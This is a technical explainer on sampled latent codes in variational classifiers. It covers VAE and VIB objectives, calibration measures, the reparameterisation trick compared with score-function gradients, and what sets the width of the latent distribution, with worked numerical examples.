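# Sampled latent codes and classification uncertainty in variational models

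## What does a latent-variable classifier do, and what would make its uncertainty honest?

A latent-variable classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes using a random intermediate vector. An ordinary image classifier passes a picture through fixed layers and outputs one set of class probabilities. A latent-variable classifier turns the picture into a probability distribution over vectors, draws a vector from that distribution, and computes class probabilities from it. Each draw gives slightly different probabilities, and a user can average them to get a single answer. These models grew out of variational inference, a family of methods that replace an intractable probability distribution with a simpler one fitted by optimisation.

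Repeatedly sampling the latent code gives an average prediction and a measure of how much the predictions vary. Whether these describe the classifier's uncertainty depends on how training shapes the distribution of codes and on what we require of a probability.

### From a digit to class probabilities

Consider a handwritten digit whose top strokes almost meet, so that some readers would take it for a 4 and others for a 9. An ordinary classifier computes ten real numbers from the pixels, one per digit. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

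p(class c) = exp(a_c) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

where a_c is the logit of class c. If "4" has a logit of 2.0, "9" has 1.6 and the other eight digits have very low ones, the softmax gives 0.60 for "4" and 0.40 for "9". Only the differences between logits matter.

A latent-variable classifier puts a vector z, the latent code, between the image x and the logits. An encoder network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z, and these define a Gaussian, the encoder distribution q(z|x). Its centre is the mean code and its standard deviation is the latent width. A second network, often a single linear layer with a softmax, computes class probabilities p(y|z) from a code. With S codes z_1, ..., z_S drawn from q(z|x), the averaged probability is

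p(y|x) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y|z_s)

Suppose three codes for the doubtful digit give "4" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. Probabilities of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.59 have the same average but almost no spread. Researchers dispute whether this difference in spread reflects ambiguity in the image (aleatoric uncertainty) or gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty).

### The variational autoencoder and its objective

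The standard way to learn a distribution over codes comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. Their variational autoencoder, or VAE, contains no labels at all. It starts from an assumed story about how images arise: nature draws a code z from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and then draws an image from a distribution p(x|z), which a decoder network computes. Given this story, Bayes' rule fixes which codes could have produced a particular image:

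p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

This is the exact posterior. For the doubtful digit, it concentrates on codes that the decoder would turn into a very similar image. Nobody can compute it directly for a neural decoder, because p(x) is an integral over every possible code. The encoder distribution q(z|x) is a tractable approximation to it.

To say how good a stand-in it is, one needs a distance of sorts between distributions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over codes drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and swapping q and p generally changes its value. Kingma and Welling start from the identity

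log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

with

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where E averages over codes drawn from q(z|x). Since the KL divergence in the identity cannot be negative, the ELBO (evidence lower bound) never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the model. Its expected log-likelihood term is high when sampled codes let the decoder reproduce the image. The KL term charges for every departure of the encoder distribution from the prior. For a fixed decoder, raising the ELBO must shrink the gap between q(z|x) and the exact posterior, since log p(x) stays put. Training maximises the ELBO by gradient ascent, which requires a way to differentiate through a random draw; the reparameterisation trick supplies one.

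### Three ways to attach a label

There are at least three ways to predict classes from a VAE's latent codes, and the latent distribution plays a different role in each.

The simplest latent-variable classifier trains a VAE first and a classifier afterwards. Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) called this model M1 in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*. They fitted the VAE to all the images, labelled or not, then drew codes for the labelled images and trained a separate classifier on those codes. The encoder therefore learns only to describe images, without using their labels. For a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the width of the encoder distribution reflects the range of codes that could have produced those pixels. A faint gap between two strokes may decide the label yet account for very few pixels, in which case encoding it precisely does little to improve the ELBO.

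Their joint model, M2, puts the label into the generative story. Nature picks a class y, independently picks a code z, and draws the image from p(x|y,z). Because the class has its own variable, z is free to carry what remains, such as slant and stroke thickness: the "style" of the digit. For a labelled image the training bound is

log p(x,y) ≥ E[log p(x|y,z)] + log p(y) − KL(q(z|x,y) ‖ p(z))

For an unlabelled image, the model averages this bound over classes, weighted by a classifier network q(y|x), and adds the entropy of q(y|x). This entropy is the average of −log q(y|x) under q(y|x), and it is largest when all classes are equally likely. With these terms alone, the classifier network would learn only from unlabelled images, so Kingma and colleagues added an ordinary classification loss on the labelled ones, weighted by 0.1 times a data-set size N.

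*Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) criticizes that added term, arguing that neither the generative model nor the inference model justifies it, so M2 amounts to two models with separate goals. Kingma and colleagues had offered a derivation that treats the class frequencies as unknown and infers them too. Whoever is right, M2 takes the class directly from q(y|x) at test time, without sampling z, and this matters more for sampled predictions. The latent width of an M2 model describes uncertainty about style, so it won't necessarily grow when a digit's class is uncertain.

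The remaining design drops reconstruction altogether. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained the encoder and the classifier together to predict labels from codes that carry limited information about the image. The information bottleneck principle behind this VIB classifier asks for a code Z that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

where the mutual information I measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the price of retaining detail. Neither quantity is computable for images and deep networks, so Alemi and colleagues bounded both. Replacing the true label frequencies given a code with a classifier p(y|z) can only lower the estimate of I(Z;Y). Replacing the true overall distribution of codes with a convenient reference distribution r(z) can only raise the estimate of I(Z;X). Together the two bounds give a loss to minimise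 over N training pairs:

J = (1/N) Σ_n { E[−log p(y_n|z)] + β KL(q(z|x_n) ‖ r(z)) }

with z drawn from q(z|x_n). The first term penalises sampled codes from which the classifier gives the true label a low probability. The KL divergence in the second is the rate of the input, and β is the KL weight. In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the encoder output 256 means and 256 standard deviations, r(z) was a standard Gaussian, and a linear layer with a softmax did the classifying. At prediction time they averaged over 12 codes, which seemed enough to capture whatever sampling had to offer.

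The loss resembles a negative ELBO with labels in place of pixels, and an unsupervised version of it with β = 1 is the VAE objective. Alemi and colleagues point out that the two are interpreted differently. A VAE starts from a generative model, and its encoder distribution approximates that model's exact posterior, so the latent width has a correct value that the encoder can miss. A VIB classifier starts from the encoder, which defines the code, and the classifier and r(z) are the approximations. The encoder has no exact posterior to match, so the latent width is whatever makes J small.

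### Calibration, and how to measure it

None of this shows whether 0.6 is a good number to output for the doubtful digit. The usual criterion is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it for a network's confidence in a prediction, which is the probability it gives its top-ranked class. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence.

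A finite test set rarely holds many predictions at exactly 0.8, so one sorts predictions into bins and compares mean confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error, ECE, is the average gap weighted by the share of predictions in each bin. Here is an invented example with 100 digits:

| Confidence bin | Digits | Mean confidence | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
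| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.09. Overall confidence is 0.81 and overall accuracy is 0.76, a difference of only 0.05, because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly cancels overconfidence in the others. ECE uses absolute gaps, so gaps in different bins don't cancel, but opposite errors within a bin still do. The lowest bin has only 20 digits, so its gap of 0.10 is within one standard error of zero and could be due to chance.

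ECE also measures calibration only for the top class. Thompson and Desai (2026), in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, call this a drawback when there are more than two classes. For example, a probability of 0.6 for "4" counts the same whether the remaining 0.4 is all on "9" or spread over every other digit.

Scores that compare each prediction with its outcome don't need bins. Log loss is −log of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the sum, over classes, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Suppose 60% of digits like the doubtful one are 4s and the rest are 9s. Stating 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "9" gives an average Brier score of 0.48 and an average log loss of 0.67. Stating 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.66 and 0.98, which are both worse. Log loss and the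 Brier score are strictly proper, which means their expected value is best when, and only when, the stated probabilities are the true ones. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, writes that a proper score does not reward cheating, whether by understating or overstating uncertainty.

The guarantee that minimising log loss gives calibrated probabilities applies to the expected loss over the whole population, but training minimises the loss on a finite sample. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer image classifier. In one stretch of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on test data got worse, so its probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

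### Calibrated and useless

A classifier can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of 4s and 9s, and a classifier ignores the image and always gives each class a probability of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, because half of the digits are 4s, but its output doesn't help identify any particular digit.

It lacks sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts, regardless of the outcomes, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. In a simulation with 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity, they compared an ideal forecaster, who used all the available information each time, with one who issued the same long-run distribution every time. A standard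 histogram of where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution was essentially flat for both.

A proper score does tell them apart. *Calibration in Context* (2026) splits the expected score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty here means the score of the base-rate forecast, and discrimination is the improvement on it that the forecasts would bring if someone recalibrated them perfectly. Three classifiers for the balanced set of 4s and 9s show the split at work with the Brier score, for which the base-rate term is 0.50:

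| Classifier | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Confidence 0.9, right 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Confidence 0.99, right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.32 | 0.196 |

The overconfident classifier has the worst ECE of the three, but its Brier score is far better than that of the constant classifier, which ignores the image. Log loss ranks the three in the same order as the Brier score but penalizes overconfidence more heavily: it is 0.33 for the calibrated 90% classifier, 0.47 for the overconfident one, and 0.69 for the constant one.

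ECE is even less reliable on small samples. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a constant prediction of 0.5 has a measured ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while a predictor that reports the true probabilities has a measured ECE of at least 1/3. If each predicted probability occurs only once, its observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so even a correct prediction of 0.6 is off by at least 0.4. Wide bins reduce this problem but hide errors within them.

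*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that compressing an input into a lower-dimensional score can lose information without any calibration check revealing the loss. A VIB classifier compresses its input by design, and its code might drop the gap between the two strokes. The classifier may then output 0.6 for every digit of that general shape and be right 60% of the time, even though the pixels contained enough information to identify many of those digits.

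### Three tests in place of "honest"

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use "honest" for a forecaster who quotes her true belief. A network has no private belief to set beside its output, so the word needs a replacement that someone can check. Three tests cover most of what people want from it:

- The frequency test: averaged probabilities match observed frequencies.
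- The error test: an uncertainty signal is higher on inputs that the model misclassifies than on inputs it classifies correctly.
- The unfamiliarity test: the signal rises for inputs that carry little information about the class, such as a digit blurred beyond recognition, or that come from outside the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe.

An uncertainty signal can be any number computed for a single input: the entropy of the averaged probability, the sample spread, the latent width or the rate. The error test and the unfamiliarity test measure only how well the signal ranks inputs, usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the error test, this is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher signal than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A useless signal scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%. Requiring the signal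 to equal the error rate would be too strict. A calibrated split of 0.6 to 0.4 between two classes implies a 40% chance of error, yet its entropy is 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thompson and Desai found the same mismatch in simulation, where a gap between mean entropy and error rate remained even with perfectly calibrated probabilities and ten million samples.

A classifier can pass the frequency test and fail the error test. If we keep the predicted class for each of the 100 digits in the first table but replace every confidence with the overall accuracy of 0.76, the ECE falls to zero and accuracy is unchanged, but confidence no longer separates mistakes from correct answers. *JUCAL* (2026) describes a modification with these effects and calls it absurd. The reverse failure is as easy to produce. With two classes, multiplying all logits by ten keeps the predictions in the same order of confidence,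 so the result of the error test doesn't change, but the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and stop matching frequencies.

Neither test constrains how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Calibration is defined for a classifier on a particular population of inputs and labels. A photograph of a shoe is outside any population of digits and has no correct label among the ten, so the classifier's confidence has no frequency of correct answers to match. Training doesn't directly constrain this behavior either, because the ELBO and the VIB loss average only over training examples.

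The unfamiliarity test provides little information about errors. The doubtful digit is ordinary handwriting, so a signal that measures unfamiliarity should be low for it, although the classifier will often get such digits wrong.

In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained a VIB classifier with a three-dimensional code on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and compared two signals, the entropy of the class probabilities and the rate. Entropy was better at detecting the classifier's own mistakes, with an AUROC of 91.2% against 84.7% for the rate. The rate was better at telling clothing from handwritten digits, which the network had never seen, with an AUROC of 92.7% against 83.2% for entropy. In the same study, dividing an ordinary network's logits by 100 produced a similar trade-off. It raised the AUROC of entropy for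 detecting digits from 73.2% to 88.9% and lowered it for detecting mistakes from 91.3% to 74.7%.

This is one small case study, and its figures may not carry over to larger models, but individual images illustrate the separation between rate and entropy. Some garments had a low rate and a high entropy. They were typical clothing under the model, but it split its probability evenly between two categories. One handbag with an unusually long handle had a high rate, but the classifier assigned it to the right class with near certainty.

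## What does the reparameterisation trick do?

Training the encoder by gradient descent requires the derivative of an average loss with respect to the parameters of the distribution that generates the codes. The reparameterisation trick estimates that derivative by writing each sampled code as a function of the encoder's outputs and separate noise. Backpropagation can then apply the chain rule layer by layer, as it does in ordinary networks.

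### Why a random draw blocks the gradient

Take a one-dimensional code z, drawn from a Gaussian q with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a loss f(z). The quantity to minimise is

L(μ, σ) = E[f(z)] = ∫ q(z) f(z) dz

The weights of the decoder or classifier appear only in f, so one can estimate their gradient by drawing samples of z, differentiating f and averaging. This doesn't work for μ and σ because they appear in q, the distribution z is drawn from. Suppose f(z) = z² and a random number generator with μ = 1 and σ = 1 returns z = 1.7. The loss is 2.89, a constant, so its derivative with respect to μ is zero. But the expected loss is μ² + σ², and its derivative with respect to μ is 2μ, which equals 2 here.

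Moving the derivative inside the integral gives the correct expression ∫ f(z) ∂q(z)/∂μ dz. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) point out in *The Concrete Distribution* that this integral doesn't have the form of an expectation over z, so averaging over sampled codes does not directly estimate it.

Brute force also works poorly. One could raise μ from 1 to 1.01, draw a new code, and divide the change in loss by 0.01. That estimate has a variance of about 120,000, because nearly all of the change comes from the randomness of the two draws. If both codes share the same noise ε, the estimate becomes 2(1 + ε) + 0.01 and its variance falls to 4. The reparameterisation trick is the limit of this shared-noise comparison as the step shrinks to zero.

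### The derivation

A Gaussian draw with mean μ and standard deviation σ has the same distribution as

z = μ + σε, with ε from a standard Gaussian

The distribution of ε has no parameters to learn. Since q(z) dz = p(ε) dε under this change of variable,

L(μ, σ) = ∫ p(ε) f(μ + σε) dε

Both parameters are now inside f, and the derivatives follow from the chain rule:

∂L/∂μ = E[f′(μ + σε)]

∂L/∂σ = E[f′(μ + σε) ε]

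For an encoder with weights φ, the gradient is E[f′(z)(∇μ + ε∇σ)], where ∇ is the derivative with respect to φ. A single draw of ε gives an unbiased estimate, one whose average over repeated draws equals the true gradient.

The derivative with respect to σ can also be written as σ E[f″(z)]. This follows from a 1958 theorem by Price, which Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra used to derive their training rules in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014). Gradient descent on this term narrows the distribution where the loss curves upwards around the mean code, because noise raises the average loss there, and widens it where the loss curves downwards. With K-dimensional codes, this version needs the full matrix of second derivatives, and the computation grows as K³, so Rezende and colleagues trained with the version that multiplies by ε, which is noisier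 but needs less computation.

### One training step

For a VAE or a VIB classifier with Gaussian codes, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of inputs, with their labels for a VIB classifier.
2. Run the encoder to get a vector μ and a vector σ for each input.
3. Draw a noise vector ε from a standard Gaussian for each input.
4. Compute z = μ + σ ⊙ ε, where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.
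5. Compute −log p(x|z) for a VAE or −log p(y|z) for a VIB classifier, and add the KL term with its weight.
6. Backpropagate with ε held fixed, and update the weights of both networks.

When the prior is a standard Gaussian, the KL term is ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − 1 − log σ_j²), which can be computed without sampling. Kingma and Welling computed it exactly and sampled only the reconstruction term. They found that one sampled code per image was enough if the batch was large, for example 100 images.

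Suppose the encoder outputs μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, and the noise is ε = −1.5. The code is then z = μ + σε = 0.2. If the loss rises with z at a slope of 3, the gradient is 3 for μ and 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5 for σ. Gradient descent therefore lowers μ and raises σ, and either change would lower z for this value of ε. With ε = 1.5 and the same slope, the gradient for σ would have been +4.5. A single draw is therefore a poor guide to the right σ, and the encoder learns σ from the average of many gradients that differ in sign.

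### Comparison with the score-function estimator

An older method leaves the parameters in the density. Since ∂q/∂μ = q ∂log q/∂μ, the troublesome integral becomes an expectation after all:

∂L/∂μ = E[f(z) ∂log q(z)/∂μ] = E[f(z)(z − μ)/σ²]

This is the score-function estimator, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. It needs only the value of the loss at each code, whereas the reparameterised estimator needs its slope.

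If f(z) = z², μ = 1 and σ = 1, then z = 1 + ε. The reparameterised estimate from one draw is 2z = 2 + 2ε. The score-function estimate, which doesn't use the slope of f, is z²ε = ε + 2ε² + ε³, and it varies more from draw to draw.

| ε | z | Reparameterised estimate | Score-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

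For a standard Gaussian, the odd powers of ε average zero, and ε², ε⁴ and ε⁶ average 1, 3 and 15. Both estimators therefore average 2, the true derivative. The variance of 2 + 2ε is 4. For the score-function estimate, the mean square is

E[(ε + 2ε² + ε³)²] = E[ε² + 4ε³ + 6ε⁴ + 4ε⁵ + ε⁶] = 1 + 0 + 18 + 0 + 15 = 34

Subtracting the squared mean, 4, leaves a variance of 30. It therefore takes between seven and eight score-function draws to match the precision of one reparameterised draw. For the derivative with respect to σ, which is also 2, the same calculation gives a variance of 12 for the reparameterised estimator and 136 for the score-function estimator.

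The gap widens for narrow codes. For general μ and σ, the two variances for the μ-derivative are 4σ² and μ⁴/σ² + 14μ² + 15σ². With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, they are 0.04 and about 114.

Adding a constant to the loss can also increase the score-function estimator's variance. Adding 100 changes no derivative, so the reparameterised estimate stays the same, but the score-function variance rises from 30 to 10,830. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant baseline from the loss. In the original example, the best baseline is 4, which reduces the variance to 14, still above the reparameterised estimator's 4.

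*Variance reduction properties of the reparameterization trick* (Xu, Quiroz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the reparameterised gradient has lower variance than the score-function gradient when the approximating Gaussian has independent coordinates and the log-density of the model is quadratic. The example meets both conditions. In other cases the score-function gradient can have the lower variance, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) shows with rapidly varying functions. For f(z) = cos(5z) and the same Gaussian, the reparameterised variance is 12.5 and the score-function variance is 0.5, because the function's slope ranges from −5 to 5 while its value stays between −1 and 1. Mohamed and colleagues therefore recommend controlling the smoothness of the learned function when training with reparameterised gradients.

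### From queues to autoencoders

The trick is much older than the VAE. Several groups derived the score-function estimator in the 1960s, one of them for the design of nuclear reactors. Ho and Cao introduced the pathwise alternative in 1983, in work on networks of queues, and called it infinitesimal perturbation analysis. The time L_t that customer t spends in a single-server queue obeys

L_t = x_t + max(L_{t−1} − a_t, 0)

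where x_t is the customer's service time and a_t is the time since the previous arrival. If a parameter lengthens every service slightly, the derivative of L_t is the derivative of x_t, plus the derivative of L_{t−1} if customer t had to wait. Delays accumulate while the server is busy and reset when it falls idle. A single simulation, with its random numbers held fixed, gives both the waiting times and their sensitivity.

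Operations researchers still use the method. *A Gradient-Based Capacity Accreditation Framework in Resource Adequacy* (2026) applies it to electricity supply, using one simulation to estimate how much each non-storage resource contributes to reliability.

In machine learning, Opper and Archambeau used gradients of Gaussian expectations for variational inference in 2009. Kingma and Welling applied the reparameterisation trick to autoencoders in 2013, after judging the score-function gradient too noisy, and their name for it is still used. Rezende and colleagues developed the same change of variable at the same time and called it stochastic backpropagation. Both papers used it to train an encoder and a decoder together.

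### Conditions, and what happens with discrete codes

The trick needs a differentiable formula that turns parameter-free noise into a code. For Gaussian, Laplace and Student's t distributions, the formula can be location plus scale times noise. Others, such as the exponential, have a convenient inverse cumulative distribution function that turns uniform noise into a draw. For Gamma, Beta and von Mises distributions, *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih, 2018) differentiates the cumulative distribution function F instead of its inverse. In one dimension this gives ∂z/∂θ = −(∂F/∂θ)/q(z) for a parameter θ, whichever algorithm drew z.

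The loss must also allow the derivative and the expectation to be swapped. Isolated kinks, like those of the ReLU activation, don't prevent this because a continuous code lands on one with probability zero. Jumps in the loss do prevent it. For example, suppose the loss is 1 when z > 0 and 0 otherwise, with μ = σ = 1. The expected loss is the probability that z exceeds 0, which rises with μ at a rate of 0.24, but the slope of the loss is zero at every sampled code, so the reparameterised gradient is zero. A count of classification errors has jumps of this kind, while log loss is smooth in the logits.

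A discrete code, such as a choice among ten categories, can change only by jumping from one value to another. To sample category k with probability π_k, one can add noise g_k = −log(−log u_k) to each log π_k, with u_k uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the category with the largest sum. The noise has a Gumbel distribution with no parameters to learn, but the derivative of the pick is zero everywhere except where the pick changes, and there it is undefined.

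Maddison and colleagues, and independently Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the hard choice with a softmax:

y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

With probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and noise 0.1 and 0.9, the second category is selected, so the hard code is (0, 1). The relaxed code is (0.40, 0.60) at temperature τ = 1 and (0.02, 0.98) at τ = 0.1. The gradient is unbiased for the relaxed model but biased for the discrete one. Lowering τ reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier, so Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. On MNIST, with 20 codes of ten categories each, they reached a negative ELBO of 101.5, compared with 110.6 for a score-function estimator (lower is better).

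Models that need a hard choice can use the "straight-through" version, which uses the hard code in the forward pass and the softmax derivative in the backward pass. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) reports straight-through estimates close to the exact gradient at τ = 0.1, while *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) argues that a bias can remain even as τ goes to 0. A two-category code suggests how both can be right. As τ shrinks, the straight-through gradient comes to depend on the average of the slopes of the loss f at 0 and 1, while the true gradient depends on f(1) − f(0). These agree for a quadratic loss, but for f(y) = y⁴ the average slope is 2 and the true difference is 1, so the straight-through gradient is twice the true gradient at any very low temperature.

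Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, studied ReinMax, a recent estimator with less bias than the plain straight-through method but far more noise. In a trained discrete VAE, its standard deviation was 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. Their modified versions have somewhat more bias than ReinMax but less noise, and trained better VAEs. With few categories, these estimators are unnecessary, because summing the loss over all categories, weighted by their probabilities, gives the exact gradient with respect to π. M2 handles the unknown class of an unlabelled digit this way.

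### Three things called variance

Papers on these models use "variance" for at least three quantities, and it is easy to carry a conclusion about one over to another.

| Quantity | What varies | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise | The estimated gradient, from one draw of ε to the next | Training only |
| Latent width | The code, for one input | Training and prediction |
| Sample spread | The class probabilities, from one code to the next | Prediction |

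The 4 and the 30 in the worked example are variances of the gradient estimates. Averaging the gradient over 100 draws would divide both by 100 and leave σ at 1. The effect of latent width depends on the estimator, since narrowing σ from 1 to 0.1 cut the reparameterised variance a hundredfold but almost quadrupled the score-function variance. Gradient noise therefore cannot measure how uncertain the model is about an input.

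Latent width and sample spread come apart because the classifier stands between them. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a probability of 0.6 at the mean code and its logit changes by w for each unit of z. With σ = 1 and w = 0.1, the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With σ = 0.1 and w = 10 it is about 0.2. The code is ten times narrower and the spread roughly ten times larger. If w is zero, the code can be as wide as it likes without any effect on the prediction. (Sampling the network's weights instead of the code produces a spread of its own, with a different interpretation.)

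### Unbiased for which objective?

The reparameterisation trick gives an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient, but the σ that minimises the objective is not necessarily an accurate measure of uncertainty. For example, the expected value of z² is smallest at μ = 0 and σ = 0, and the trick gives unbiased gradients for this objective regardless of the input or how ambiguous its label is. A different loss or KL weight would give a different σ, and the gradients would still be unbiased. Any argument that σ measures uncertainty accurately therefore has to be based on the objective.

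Alemi and colleagues also trained their VIB classifier by reparameterisation, which gave an unbiased gradient from a single code per image. As they reduced the KL weight towards zero, the encoder's standard deviations also shrank towards zero and the network became almost deterministic. Its error was then higher on test digits than on training digits, a sign of overfitting. If the standard deviations were read as a measure of uncertainty, they would have indicated almost no uncertainty about the codes just when the model was generalising less well.

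## What determines how wide the latent distribution is?

Training balances the need for precise codes, which narrows the encoder distribution, against the KL term, which pulls it towards the prior. The resulting width depends on the KL weight, how much noise the model assumes in the data, and how strongly the second network's output responds to its code.

### A model small enough to solve

Suppose each input is a single number x, and the decoder's story is x = wz + noise, where z comes from a standard Gaussian and the noise has variance v. For a given input, let the encoder distribution have mean m and variance s². With KL weight β, training maximises

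−[(x − wm)² + w²s²]/(2v) − (β/2)(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives the optimal latent variance:

s² = β / (β + w²/v)

The ratio w²/v measures how precisely an input determines its code. With w = 2 and v = 1 it equals 4, and the latent variance depends on β as follows.

| KL weight β | Latent variance | Latent width | True codes within one width of the mean code, for x = 0 |
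|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.16 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 89% |

Under the decoder's generative model, Bayes' rule gives an exact posterior variance of 0.2, which the encoder matches when β = 1. A Gaussian has 68% of its mass within one standard deviation of its mean, so the last column should be 68%. The encoder distribution is overconfident about the code at β = 0.1 and underconfident at β = 4, although the data and the decoder are the same in all three rows.

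Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by v gives βv/(βv + w²), so β and v affect the width only through their product. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) note the same equivalence for deep VAEs with Gaussian pixels, where any change to β can be matched by a change to the noise variance that gives identical gradient updates, once the learning rate is adjusted. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about β and the decoder's precision (the inverse of its noise variance). The choice of v therefore still affects the latent width when β is left at 1, and many public implementations set v to 1.

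Learning v from the data removes that arbitrary choice, but if the decoder reconstructs its training images almost perfectly, the likelihood keeps improving as v shrinks towards zero. In *Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection*, Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2021) call this variance shrinkage and point out that the near-zero variance does not reflect performance on test data. They are concerned with the variance of the output pixels, but according to the formula, a small v also makes the latent variance small. With β = 1, w = 2 and v = 0.01, the latent variance is only 0.0025.

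The formula does not contain the input x, so only the mean code changes with x. Under this model x has a variance of w² + v = 5, so x = 10 lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, but its latent width is 0.45, the same as for x = 0. The exact posterior also has a constant width, so the approximation is not at fault. Lucas and colleagues gave their linear VAE a single covariance matrix for all inputs and proved that it could still reach the best possible likelihood.

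### Nonlinear decoders

With a nonlinear decoder, the width can vary from input to input. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, approximated log p(x|z) near the mean code by its value, slope and curvature there. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, the best Gaussian covariance under a standard Gaussian prior is

Σ = (I − H/β)⁻¹

In the one-dimensional linear model, H is −w²/v, which gives the earlier formula again. For pixels with unit noise variance and a piecewise-linear decoder, −H equals JᵀJ, where J contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every coordinate of the code. A coordinate that changes many pixels strongly gets a narrow distribution, and one that barely affects the image gets a distribution almost as wide as the prior. The width can differ between inputs because J can, but it depends on how sensitive the reconstruction is to the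 code. Whether the width responds usefully to damaged or unfamiliar images has to be measured.

The derivation assumes that each input can have its own best covariance and that third and higher derivatives contribute little. The second assumption is safer when β is small, because the codes then stay near the mean. Kumar and Poole checked the approximation on MNIST with 12-dimensional codes and 5,000 held-out images. The approximate and actual objectives stayed close over a wide range of β and agreed best at small values. This is good evidence for the approximate objective, but weaker evidence for the predicted width of any one image's latent distribution. They also compared the structure of Σ⁻¹ and JᵀJ for a few individual test images and found the two matrices close in many of them.

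### The width of a classifier's codes

The same algebra works for a VIB classifier if log p(y|z) takes the place of log p(x|z). Take two classes and a one-dimensional code, with a logit of az for class 1 and a standard Gaussian as the reference distribution r(z). Hold a and the mean code fixed, and let p be the probability of class 1 at the mean code. The slope of the log loss depends on which label is correct, but its curvature is a²p(1−p) for both labels. To second order, the part of the loss that depends on the latent variance is

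½a²p(1−p)s² + (β/2)(s² − log s²)

and its minimum lies at

s² ≈ β / (β + a²p(1−p))

With a = 4 and β = 0.01, the calculation gives these values. The last column is the latent width multiplied by the slope of the probability, ap(1−p). The calculation is illustrative, since real training also changes a and the mean codes.

| Probability at the mean code | Curvature | Latent width | Approximate sample spread |
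|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

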